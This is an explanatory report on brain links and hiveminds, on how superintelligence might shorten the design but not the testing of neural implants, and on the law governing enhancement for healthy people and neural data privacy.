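There are good reasons not to rely on this prediction. Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. Even a system of 100 parts can be split into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, and the calculation has to compare such splits to find the weakest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that a simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a person, which most people would take as a reason to doubt the theory. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* questions whether consciousness has to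 be unified in other animals. De Haan and colleagues write that clear evidence of a single consciousness in split-brain patients would directly challenge IIT.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that a combined mind can contain smaller minds without replacing them. As Cochrane explains, Roelofs also argues that the number of persons need not match the number of unified consciousnesses. Two people with different personalities might therefore share one stream of experience and still be two people. IIT does not allow this, because it counts only the system with the highest Φ and excludes any smaller system inside it. Under IIT, people who linked their minds this way might cease to exist as separate subjects, while on Roelofs's view they could survive as part of a larger mind.

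### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, argue that merging minds could be good for people. In their terms, a group has rational unity when its members share beliefs, goals and plans, and phenomenological unity when they share experiences. Both come in degrees, and a close couple already has some rational unity. In the strictest kind of hivemind, members would no longer have moral value as separate agents.

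They first argue that moral views have changed so much over the centuries that people should be willing to question individualism too. They then argue that linked people could benefit by becoming more intimate, solving harder problems, behaving less selfishly, and finding meaning in belonging to something larger that might outlive their bodies.

The argument about solving problems is the most persuasive, but it mainly supports sharing knowledge and plans, which people can do without sharing a mind. Merging would not necessarily make people less selfish either, because ten people who became one agent might treat each other perfectly and still exploit everyone else.

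Danaher and Petersen also answer the objection that earlier attempts to put the group first, such as communist regimes, caused terrible suffering. They blame much of this on coercion and insist that nobody should join a hivemind without consent. They say members who keep enough individuality should be free to leave. They think the closest comparison to losing it entirely is consensual euthanasia, so they advise people to try moderate links first. This is sensible, but moderate links might reveal little about full merging, because the people in them would still be separate.

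Privacy would be a problem well before linked minds stopped being separate. Sotala and Valpola point out that linked people might expose secrets that others had entrusted to them. A friend who confided in one partner never agreed to tell the other. Zohny and Savulescu warn that one partner might psychologically dominate the other.

Links could weaken dissent too, which would make groups easier to mislead. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, a majority is right about 84% of the time. If the link makes all of them adopt the first person's answer, they are right only 70% of the time, and their agreement makes the answer look more reliable than it is. The receivers in the BrainNet experiment learned to discount an unreliable sender, but they could only because the two senders' signals stayed separate. Sotala and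 Valpola imagine an enemy creating a flawed digital mind to join a group and spread false information or unwanted preferences.

Responsibility is harder to divide when a desire has no clear source. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing accounts of group action do not handle this well. A company's directors can each say what they wanted and how they voted, but a linked person might act on a desire that came from someone else, or from an AI managing the link. The paper recommends treating agency and responsibility as matters of degree, and looking at how directly a link acts on the brain and which way information flows. Sebo's *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* likewise describes current thinking about what people owe each other as highly individualistic.

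### Sharing pain, memories and decisions

Suppose Ana and Ben first link the parts of their brains that handle pain. Ben burns his hand, and Ana feels the pain too. It is already unclear whether they share one pain or each have their own. This matters little in practice, because everyone knows whose hand needs treatment. A filter could limit the pain Ana receives and add a faint tingle to mark it as Ben's.

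Ana and Ben then share memories. Ben once promised to repay his sister £1,000, and Ana now remembers making that promise. She does not owe the money, since remembering a promise is different from making one, and the sister accepted Ben's word rather than hers. But if the memory isn't labelled as Ben's, Ana may believe that she made the promise. A label would help at first, but people often remember a fact long after forgetting where they learned it, so a written record would be safer. Neither the label nor the record would protect the sister's privacy if she had told Ben why she needed the money.

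Finally, they link the activity involved in making decisions. Ana mildly supports a plan to build flats on their street, at +0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. Ben strongly opposes it, at −1. If w is the share of each person's leaning that comes from the other, then

new leaning = (1 − w) × own leaning + w × other person's leaning

With w at 0.2, Ana's leaning falls to +0.28 and she still votes for the flats. With w at 0.4, it falls to −0.04, so she and Ben both vote against them. If Ben had persuaded her in conversation, she would have heard reasons she could assess. Here his stronger feeling may have decided both votes. Counting both gives him extra influence, but counting only one takes a vote away from Ana.

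At this stage it also becomes unclear who made a promise. If Ana and Ben rent a flat while linked and later disconnect, a court could hold each liable for the full rent, as courts already can with joint tenants, without deciding which of them agreed to the lease or how many minds signed it. Blame for a crime would be harder to assign. If Ben's anger led Ana to hit someone, a log of the link might show where the anger began, but it would also be a detailed record of both people's mental lives.

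The simplest safeguard would be for the link to transmit facts and block preferences. No filter could do this perfectly, since Ben's memory of a noisy building site includes his opinion of building sites. Ana and Ben could also disconnect for a day before voting or signing a contract, then each confirm the decision alone. Ana would keep what she had learned from Ben, but his current feelings would no longer directly affect hers.

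Each of them would also need a way to disconnect without the other's agreement, using a switch that the link could not influence. After years together, a sudden break might be dangerous because their brains could have come to depend on each other. Soon after split-brain surgery, some patients have one hand that moves outside their conscious control. Ana and Ben might therefore need to reduce the link gradually, through a process that either could start without the other being able to stop it.

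## What superintelligence would make cheaper, and what would still take time

Superintelligence would make it far cheaper to design implants, new senses and links between minds. It would reduce the cost of testing them by less, because tests would still have to wait for tissue to scar and heal and for people to learn to use the enhancements. How soon a particular enhancement became available would depend largely on how much of its development consisted of this waiting rather than thinking.

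### From discovery to upkeep

The cost of an enhancement falls into seven stages. Most of them mix thinking, physical work that robots could eventually do, and waiting.

| Stage | Thinking | Physical work | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choosing experiments and interpreting them | Preparing tissue and making recordings | Cells grow and animals learn at their own pace |
| Device design | Nearly all of it | Building prototypes | Very little |
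| Animal and human testing | Planning trials and analysing results | Operations, scans and check-ups | Months or years to see whether tissue scars or devices fail |
| Manufacture | Planning the production line | Nearly all of it | Building the factory |
| Surgery | Planning a route around blood vessels | Opening the skull and inserting electrodes | Healing |
| Personal calibration | Fitting the decoder or stimulation to one brain | Very little | The user's own practice |
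| Upkeep | Software updates and finding faults | Replacement operations | Healing again after each one |

A superintelligence could do the thinking for little more than the cost of running it. Physical work would get cheaper more slowly, because someone first has to build the robots and laboratories. Hiring more staff does not shorten waiting periods, though each day of waiting may cost little.

Robots can already do the most delicate step of implant surgery, inserting the threads, quickly. Neuralink's robot takes 1.5 seconds per insertion, according to CFi.CN's *Neuralink临床突破加速 人机协同产业化提速* (2026). At that rate, all 64 threads of an implant would take about a minute and a half. Elon Musk promised high-volume production and "almost entirely automated" surgery for 2026, according to the industry news site Fierce Biotech. Automation could save surgeons a lot of time, but patients would still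 need weeks to heal.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and once built neural probes as a researcher, offers a way to think about this. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In the same way, argues Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, people should ask how much a task would benefit from extra intelligence, and what would hold it back once intelligence was plentiful. He calls the benefit the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five things that limit it:

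- The outside world has its own speed. Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time, and many have to follow one another because each depends on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Neuroscientists have never recorded every neuron involved in a human thought.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than people can in a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another.
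- People impose constraints, including trial law, habits and the decisions of governments. An AI that respected them would have to wait for volunteers.
- Physical laws set absolute limits. An implant gives off heat, for example, and the skull blurs electrical signals.

The brain's complexity may matter less for implants than it first appears, because an implant that keeps measuring and correcting itself needs to predict only the next moment of brain activity. It doesn't need to predict exact activity an hour ahead, which may never be possible. The Spanish vision implant already works roughly this way, using the activity just before each pulse to predict the response.

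Amodei also argues that intelligence gradually finds ways around most of these limits, and that only physical laws are absolute. A superintelligence might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, build instruments that collect the missing data, or improve how trials work. This is plausible, but each substitute takes time to validate. A simulation of ten years of scarring can't be trusted until someone has compared it with real brains, and the oldest arrays in Hahn's study had been in place for only 7.3 years.

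His forecast assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Superintelligence could be more capable still, so he may underestimate how fast the thinking would go, though the time spent waiting would change much less.

### A fifteen-year project

Suppose a new implant would take 15 years to develop without AI, with 6 years of design followed by 9 years of testing. If AI makes design ten times faster and leaves testing alone, then

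total time = 6/10 + 9 = 9.6 years

The project takes 9.6 years instead of 15, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Making design another ten times faster would save only about six and a half months. Even instant design would leave 9 years of testing, so the project would still be less than 1.7 times as fast as it was originally.

Now suppose testing consists of three rounds of three years each, and engineers improve the implant after each round. The table keeps the tenfold gain in design and changes only the testing.

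| Change to testing | Years of testing | Total years | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9.6 | 1.6 times |
| Simulation makes one round unnecessary | 6 | 6.6 | 2.3 times |
| An early measure cuts each round to one year | 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 times |
| Three designs go through a single round together | 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 times |
| Three designs together, with the early measure | 1 | 1.6 | 9.4 times |

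Once design is fast, shortening the tests saves much more time than speeding up design further. Simulation can shorten them only where it reproduces the failures that real tissue would cause. Testing three designs at once can also save time, but it needs three times as many volunteers per round, and it misses the best design if engineers would have thought of it only after seeing the first results.

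A surrogate is an early measure that researchers use in place of an outcome that takes longer to appear. For example, engineers can test how long an implant's coating will last by aging it faster in hot salt water. By a common rule of thumb, materials age twice as fast for every 10 °C of extra warmth, so a coating at 67 °C ages eight times as fast as at body temperature, and fifteen months of testing represents ten years. But the test cannot predict scarring, because salt water has no immune system. Electrical performance can also mislead as a surrogate, because it did not always match the damage found on electrodes removed from patients.

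Larger trials help researchers find rare harms. If a complication affects 1 person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With enough volunteers, researchers could find an early complication within a year, but one that begins in the tenth year would not show up until then, however many people they enrolled.

### Why a weak enhancement takes longer to test

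Amodei thinks much of the delay in drug trials comes from measuring treatments that barely work. When something works very well, approval is faster, and he cites the nine months it took for COVID vaccines. The number of people a trial needs depends steeply on the size of the benefit. For a simple comparison between two groups, a standard approximation is

people per group ≈ 16/d²

where d is the benefit measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people differ from one another. A benefit of one standard deviation needs about 16 people per group, while a benefit of a fifth of one needs about 400.

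A speech implant is easy to test in someone who cannot speak, because the benefit is obvious within days. Testing a memory implant that made healthy people slightly better at remembering names would require brain surgery on hundreds of volunteers. Superintelligence could help most by designing implants with large effects, which can be tested on fewer people. But a large benefit would not speed up the search for late side effects, which healthy users have more reason to worry about than patients do.

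### What AI has done for research so far

Scientists' reports fit this pattern. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, while about a quarter reported a smaller one.

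Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the team recruited participants through online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented. The survey also cannot show that AI caused the bottleneck to move. But the direction of the move makes sense, because a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, whereas a laboratory has to make a protein and put it in a living system to learn what it does. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that robots are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. AI has proved important theorems this year, but experimental biology has not sped up nearly as much.

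Checking AI's output also takes time. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models what might happen if AI took over all research work except the physical tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the same research budget would produce 15 to 16 times as much in fields such as computing and statistics. In laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks, it would produce three to four times as much. In the model, wide use of 2026 AI multiplies chemistry's output for the same budget by 1.41.

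These results come from a model, and they describe how much research gets done, not how quickly any one project finishes. A laboratory could test four implants instead of one and still need three years for each. People would have more devices to choose from, but the first good one might not arrive much sooner.

There is less evidence from neuroscience. Anthropic works with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, which develops proteins that reveal when neurons are active. It also works with the Allen Institute, where AI agents are meant to take over slow analysis, coordination and experimental tasks, Fortune (2026) reported in February. These are plans rather than measured gains. AI's clearest contribution to brain devices so far is shortening calibration. Tang and Huth's language decoder now needs about an hour of scans from a new person instead of 16 hours.

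In a survey reported in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of scientists thought AI would speed up discovery in their field. But their answers are forecasts, and the 250 respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). All of them already used ChatGPT through a plan for researchers.

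### How much progress could fit into ten years

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a few tools and techniques, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Scientists could have made many of these discoveries earlier. They had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If such delays came from a lack of cleverness, AI could find these tools at least ten times faster.

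This is a good argument about tools, but it looks stronger in hindsight because we know that CRISPR worked. Other ideas must have looked as promising at the time, and researchers needed experiments to find out that they were useless. Amodei allows for some of this. He doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, because new hardware and experiments need several attempts, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, since many projects can run side by side.

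He applies the same forecast to neuroscience and expects progress along four routes:

- drugs and genetics
- finer measurement and control of neurons
- better theories of how the brain computes, partly from studying artificial networks
- behavioural methods, including AI coaches

He thinks that together these could cure most mental illness and improve ordinary people's focus, mood and thinking. Only the second route clearly requires devices that act on neurons, so a healthy person who wanted to concentrate better might get a drug for it years before a worthwhile implant. He doesn't expect mind uploading within the 5 to 10 years.

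The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. At that pace, it would grow about 108-fold in fifty years and about 11,700-fold in a hundred. If his forecast of a compressed century held for implants, they would go from recording 1,000 neurons to somewhere between 108,000 and 12 million. That might be enough for far better speech and vision implants, and the upper figure reaches the millions of connections that Sotala and Valpola thought two merging minds would need. Even 12 million is a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons, although a new recording method might beat the trend.

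### Faster forecasts and sceptics

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is bolder about brain devices, has long predicted that in the 2030s microscopic robots will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud. He argues that information technology improves exponentially and that biology is becoming a branch of it. In September 2026 he joined Subsense, a start-up that wants to send magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

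Subsense is still doing preclinical work, including experiments on mice, and the headset it displayed was a mock-up. That does not rule out Kurzweil's date, particularly if superintelligence comes soon. But his comparison with computing leaves out the main difficulty, which is how long testing takes. Engineers can test a new chip soon after making it, but learning the long-term effects of a particle that spreads through the brain means leaving it there for years, and it may be impossible to remove.

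Companies' own targets are for patients. CFi.CN reports that Neuralink aims to win approval for its first implant in 2029 and to launch Blindsight in 2030. On 3 December 2026, zhangguanghua (2026) expected the first Blindsight operation before the end of the year (*Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). The FDA had given Blindsight "breakthrough" status more than two years earlier. Vance, who has reported on Neuralink for eight years, writes that he cannot claim to know how fast AI or implants will progress.

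Sceptics argue that the time AI can save is limited by the share of a project it speeds up. Blekhman calculates in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time, doing both a hundred times faster saves less than 5%. His example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six modules is AI-led drug design. Others make compounds quickly and test them in cells and mice, and the company built its own animal facility to save time.

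The arithmetic is right, but Amodei means a different kind of AI, one that runs experiments and invents new methods as well as reading papers. Capable's laboratory partly supports him, because it shows that clever organisation can remove a lot of delay. But it cannot show in 24 hours how a mouse will be doing in a year. Both sides could therefore be right about different enhancements, depending on how long each one has to stay in the body before people can trust it.

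### Which enhancements would still take longest

The table ranks the options by how much would remain if design became nearly free, starting with the least.

| Rank | Enhancement | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wearable senses, such as a compass belt or infrared lenses | Short safety tests and up to a few weeks of practice |
| 2 | Reading the brain from outside the skull | Trials without surgery, provided enough information gets through the bone |
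| 3 | Implants that read speech or movement | Surgery, healing and years of safety data from healthy people |
| 4 | Implants that write touch, images or a new sense | All of that, plus learning what the signals mean and checking for damage to existing senses |
| 5 | Links that carry words between two implants | Reading and writing implants that both work, and two willing people |
| 6 | Links that carry concepts or join experiences | Long recordings of both people, precise control of neurons, and perhaps years for the brains to adapt |

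Wearable devices come first mainly because people can take them off. Engineers could try dozens of versions on the same volunteers in a year, and a bad one would do little lasting harm. An implant needs an operation each time the hardware changes. Developers could avoid some of these operations by implanting more electrodes than they need at first, then improving the software. New software alone restored Noland Arbaugh's control of his cursor.

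A new colour pigment in the eye needs no brain surgery, but the genetic change is probably permanent, so healthy people would want years of evidence first. It therefore probably belongs near the implants rather than beside lenses that someone can throw away.

Word links rank fifth only because they need both kinds of implant. Once those implants were safe, the link itself would be mostly software and might take months to develop. For the last row, it is unclear what a trial would measure, because even with perfect hardware, nobody knows how to tell whether two people share one experience.

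Learning could also get faster. Amodei suggests that AI might find a way to return an adult brain to an earlier, more adaptable state. If that worked, a new sense might take days to learn instead of weeks. The treatment might also disturb existing skills and memories, so it would need long tests of its own.

How long people have to wait also depends on how much evidence they want. Ten years of data on an implant in healthy people would take ten years to collect, even if a superintelligence designed the implant. Someone willing to rely on one year of data could have it nine years earlier, but would take a risk that nobody could yet measure.

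### Low cost and low price

A device that costs little to make may still be expensive to buy. Suppose an implant costs $500 to manufacture and fit, after a testing programme that cost $500 million. Recovering the cost of testing would add $50,000 per user if 10,000 people had the implant, but only $50 if 10 million did. A popular enhancement could therefore become cheap, while one that suits only a few people could stay expensive even if design were free and robots did the surgery.

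According to *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?* (Hale, 2026), Neuralink's implant has no price yet and trial participants pay nothing. Analysts cited by CFi.CN assume $50,000 per operation and estimate a potential US market of $44.6 billion, or about 890,000 operations. The $50,000 figure is a guess about what buyers or insurers would pay. If only one company could sell the implants, the cost of making them could fall a long way without lowering that price.

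## Whether the law would allow healthy people to enhance themselves

A cheap and well-designed implant would be no use to a healthy person if no surgeon could legally fit it. Device law in 2026 deals mainly with treating disease and was not designed for healthy people. Whether it should let them have implants depends partly on whether people have a right to change themselves.

### The right to change one's own body

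In the early 1990s the philosopher Max More defined morphological freedom as the ability to alter one's bodily form at will, through technologies such as surgery and genetic engineering. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, argues that people have a right to this ability because it follows from more familiar rights. People have a right to live and to seek happiness, and since they disagree about what happiness is, they need the freedom to pursue their own version of it. That freedom means little to someone whose body is under another person's control, so people also have a right to their own bodies. Since happiness sometimes requires changing the body, they have a right to change it. Sandberg also applies this argument to the brain. He argues that freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity, and that a ban on altering the brain would keep people from mental states they might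 otherwise reach.

This is a negative right, which means others must not interfere but need not help. Sandberg says that if a man wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but they don't have to assist him. A surgeon could therefore refuse to fit an implant, and taxpayers could refuse to pay for it.

The same right protects people who refuse. Sandberg imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing every disabled person, including those who regard their disability as part of who they are. He thinks banning compulsory treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce people who declined as irresponsible, so they would also need protection from discrimination.

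Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a troublesome special case. Setting these aside is reasonable when the enhancement is something like green skin. But many brain implants might fall under the exception, and a device that changes what its user wants also changes the person who would later decide whether to keep it.

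Critics reply that some changes would degrade people even if they chose them freely. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence or worthiness, which people already have to very different degrees. Bostrom sees no reason why a greatly enhanced person should lack either. Some people would change themselves for the worse, just as some live badly now, but he thinks persuasion and education are better remedies than a ban. In his view, a liberal democracy should normally restrict morphological freedom only when someone uses it to harm others.

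### Objections from human nature

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas is mainly concerned with children whose parents choose their genes. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *The Future of Human Nature*, he argues that an enhanced child would grow up seeing herself as partly someone else's project and would share the authorship of her life with them. He concludes that the state should prevent genetic enhancement. The review objects that genes do not program a person, because they are only one of many influences on development. Bostrom adds that a child whose parents chose her genes has as much choice over her life as one whose genes were left to chance.

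These replies work less well for implants. A parent's influence over a child's genes ends at conception, but a parent or company could keep adjusting the software in a child's brain for years. Habermas's argument is therefore a good reason to treat children differently, but it gives little reason to object when an adult chooses an implant for herself.

Michael Sandel accepts that concern for autonomy cannot explain unease about adults who enhance themselves. *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) locates the problem in a "drive to mastery" that leaves people unable to appreciate their talents as gifts they did not wholly earn. This argument could persuade someone to turn down an implant, but it is a weak basis for a law, because the state would be enforcing an attitude. A review on the blog Crooked Timber of his later book, also titled *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), notes that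 Sandel does not explicitly call for prohibition.

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, shares Sandel's unease but finds his argument incomplete. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, published in The New Atlantis, Kass points out that smallpox and cancer are also given by nature, so we cannot decide which gifts to keep by gratitude alone. His own objection is that a person merely undergoes the change made by a drug or an implant, whereas someone who overcomes fear by facing frightening things can understand how the effort produced the courage. He asks whether a person would know physics if chips in their brain had downloaded a physics textbook.

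That question is fair to ask about uploading knowledge, and even more so about mood stimulation, which can make someone cheerful for no reason they could give. But it hardly applies to new senses. People who wore the compass belt spent weeks learning what its signals meant as they moved around, which is much the kind of intelligible effort Kass admires.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gives lawmakers a stronger reason to restrict enhancement, because his objection concerns people who do not enhance themselves. In *Transhumanism* (2004), he argues that equal rights rest on the belief that all humans share an essence that matters more than their differences in looks or intelligence. If some people modify that essence, they may claim greater rights than people who have not. He also warns that good and bad traits are connected, so people without jealousy might also be without love.

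Bostrom answers that Western societies have already extended full moral status to women, to non-white people and to men without property, without anyone else losing theirs. He also expects a continuous range of modified people, not two hostile species. The tallest 90% of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth but don't. This reply is strong for modest enhancements but less reassuring if a small group gains abilities that let it escape the law, since institutions protect the short from the tall partly because no group of tall people can overpower the police. Even then, Fukuyama's worry supports guarantees of equal rights and limits on particular powers more clearly than it supports a ban on infrared vision.

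### The reversal test

Perhaps some of this opposition is simply a preference for things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment that showed such a preference. Researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered a swap, and about 90% kept what they had.

Bostrom and Ord propose a check for this bias. Suppose someone thinks that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Ask whether lowering it would be good. If they say no to that as well, they are claiming that the present level x is a local optimum:

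V(x − ε) < V(x) and V(x + ε) < V(x)

Here V is how good the consequences are and ε is a small change. Few points on a curve are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if humanity were at one. The objector must therefore give a reason to think it is. If the objector gives none, that suggests bias, but it does not prove that the change would be good.

In a second version, a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. A gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and nearly everyone would approve of using it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord argue that if people should not poison the water again to prevent this, the higher intelligence must be acceptable, and there was good reason to use the therapy even without the poison.

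They discuss four ways an objector might meet the challenge:

- Evolution may have already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- The change may cost more than it is worth. If everyone became four inches taller, doors and clothes would have to change for no obvious benefit.
- The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains.
- A large enough change might replace the person instead of benefiting them.

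Bostrom and Ord think none of these succeeds against a moderate, safe increase in intelligence, and that seems right. But they acknowledge that their reversal test gives a less definite verdict on large changes and cannot fully deal with objections based on rights or duties. The test also has little force against Sandel, who seems to think parents should control their children's traits less than they do now and so does not defend the status quo. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that there is another way to meet the burden of proof and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors believed.

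Few people would want to lose a sense, so the test gives some reason to doubt objections to gaining one. It is much less useful for judging whether to join two minds, which is neither a small change nor clearly the opposite of anything. It also assumes that the enhancement is medically safe and affordable, which a regulator would still have to find out.

### What a healthy adult would face today

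A healthy American who wants a speech implant to dictate silently could try to join a trial, but current trials recruit people with conditions such as paralysis or ALS. A trial in healthy people would be possible. US rules let the FDA consider the knowledge a study would produce as well as the benefit to participants, and healthy volunteers routinely take part in early drug trials. A company would still have to persuade the FDA and an ethics committee that the knowledge justified opening a healthy person's skull.

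In the United States, medical law covers enhancements as well as treatments, because the legal definition of a device includes anything intended to affect the structure or function of the body. Even purely decorative contact lenses count as medical devices and require a prescription, so infrared lenses would too. A compass belt that only showed its wearer the way north would probably fall outside the definition. The FDA also does not generally enforce device rules against low-risk wellness products, but that policy does not extend to implants.

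To sell a high-risk implant, a company needs FDA approval for a stated use. The agency must weigh the "probable benefit to health" against the probable risk of injury or illness. The benefit is large for someone who cannot speak, but it is hard to say how an implant would benefit the health of the woman in Ohio. If the health benefit were zero, the risk would still be too large even if better engineering cut the chance of a serious complication from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. Superintelligence could therefore make implants much safer without making them approvable for healthy people.

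The FDA has found ways round this problem before. It has approved lasers that let people do without glasses, and in 2006 it approved silicone breast implants for cosmetic use in women aged 22 and over. It can also use surveys of how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. A survey of people with obesity supported its 2015 approval of an implant that had missed its main target for weight loss. A similar survey could measure how much risk people would accept for silent dictation, but they would have to imagine a benefit they had never experienced. The FDA would also have to decide whether a purely competitive advantage should count as a benefit.

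Off-label use looks like an easier route. Once the FDA approves a device for one purpose, doctors may generally use it for another, although the manufacturer may not promote that use. If a speech implant were approved for people with ALS, a willing surgeon might fit one in a healthy person. However, the federal law that protects off-label use of devices refers to treating a patient's "condition or disease", so it may not cover healthy people. Surgeons would also worry about lawsuits, and hospitals could refuse to allow the operation. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to ban particular uses of a device while leaving others legal.

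Human growth hormone shows how an off-label market can develop and how the definition of treatment can widen. Sandel reports that by 1996, 40% of prescriptions were for uses the FDA had not approved, as some doctors gave it to short but healthy children. Eli Lilly then persuaded the agency to approve it for healthy children expected to be among the shortest 1% of adults, which for boys meant an adult height under five feet three inches. Sandel asks why the line should be there and not higher. Yet a legislature can also firmly shut out enhancement. Congress made it a crime to distribute the hormone for anything other than authorised medical uses, punishable by up to five years in prison.

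The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also covers some devices whose makers claim no medical purpose. Its Annex XVI includes equipment that sends electric currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. In 2022 the European Commission put this equipment in the highest risk class. A magnetic stimulator sold to improve concentration must therefore meet much the same standards as one sold to treat depression.

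A medical device may carry risks if its benefits to patients outweigh them, but a device under Annex XVI must pose no risk, or none beyond the maximum acceptable for its use. The regulator therefore does not have to decide how valuable better concentration is. This avoids the FDA's difficulty but leaves little room for a risky device with a large benefit. The wording also omits ultrasound and devices that only record, so an implant that read silent speech and was sold with no medical claim would fit the rule poorly, if at all.

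A surgeon might also face criminal charges. In 2018 the Court of Appeal in England ruled on the case of a body modifier who had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple and split a third's tongue. All three had agreed, but the court held that their consent was no defence to causing serious injury without medical justification. English law accepts cosmetic surgery by doctors, so an implant fitted in a hospital would be more likely to be legal. The case still shows that a country can recognise a right to one's own body without accepting everything Sandberg derives from it.

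### Laws on brain data

Legislators have moved faster on mental privacy, the protection against others reading, storing or using information from a person's brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought an EEG headset from the US company Emotiv. His recordings went to Emotiv's cloud, and he could not export them without a paid licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device.

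| Measure | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | Binding, but leaves the detailed rules to ordinary legislation | In force since 2021 |
| The Emotiv judgment | Binds the parties to the case; influential elsewhere | Final |
| Colorado | Companies covered by the state's privacy law need consent to use neural data, if the data is for identifying people | In force since August 2024 |
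| California | People can limit how covered companies use their neural data | In force since January 2025 |
| Montana | Adds neural data to a genetic privacy law that requires consent | In force since October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Requires consent for data from the brain and spinal cord | In force since July 2026 |
| MIND Act | None yet; would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and recommend rules | Proposed in September 2025; lapses if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027 |
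| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology | Not binding; member states should report on what they do about it | Adopted in November 2025; the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026 |

The state laws differ in what they cover. California's includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, so a wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand could come under its law but not under Connecticut's. Colorado's law covers only data used to identify people, so it might not apply to a company that only wanted to know what its users felt. Consent also offers little protection when a speech implant cannot work without recording the brain, because refusing would mean giving up the implant.

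None of these measures gives anyone a right to obtain an enhancement. A government could fully protect mental privacy and still ban every implant for healthy people. Chile's amendment might stop a company from keeping a person's brain recordings, but it would not require a surgeon to implant a device or a regulator to approve one. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigned for Chile's change, also calls for fair access to mental augmentation. Fair access would require somebody to provide the augmentation, which goes far beyond Sandberg's negative right.

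### Four ways to regulate enhancement

A country that decided to write rules for enhancement would have four broad choices.

| Regime | Adults | Children | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Lose the choice, unless they travel or buy illegally | Protected from their parents' ambitions, but may lose a useful device | Protected from enhanced rivals, but not from those who come home with implants |
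| Prescription | A doctor decides whether they have a good enough reason | Doctors can refuse parents, though standards may drift | Little protection, since a doctor's duty is mainly to the patient |
| Licensing | Can choose among approved devices and clinics, with conditions | An age limit is easy to apply | Conditions can protect them, for example by restricting recording in public |
| Free choice with liability | Widest choice, with compensation if something goes wrong | Depend on their parents' judgement | Can sue after the harm, if they can prove its cause |

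Banning an enhancement makes most sense where a mistake would harm many people or could not be undone. It would make no sense to ban a removable belt that lets the wearer feel magnetic north. Requiring a prescription would use a system that already exists, but doctors would have to decide questions that medicine cannot answer, such as whether wanting to sense north is a good enough reason to prescribe the belt.

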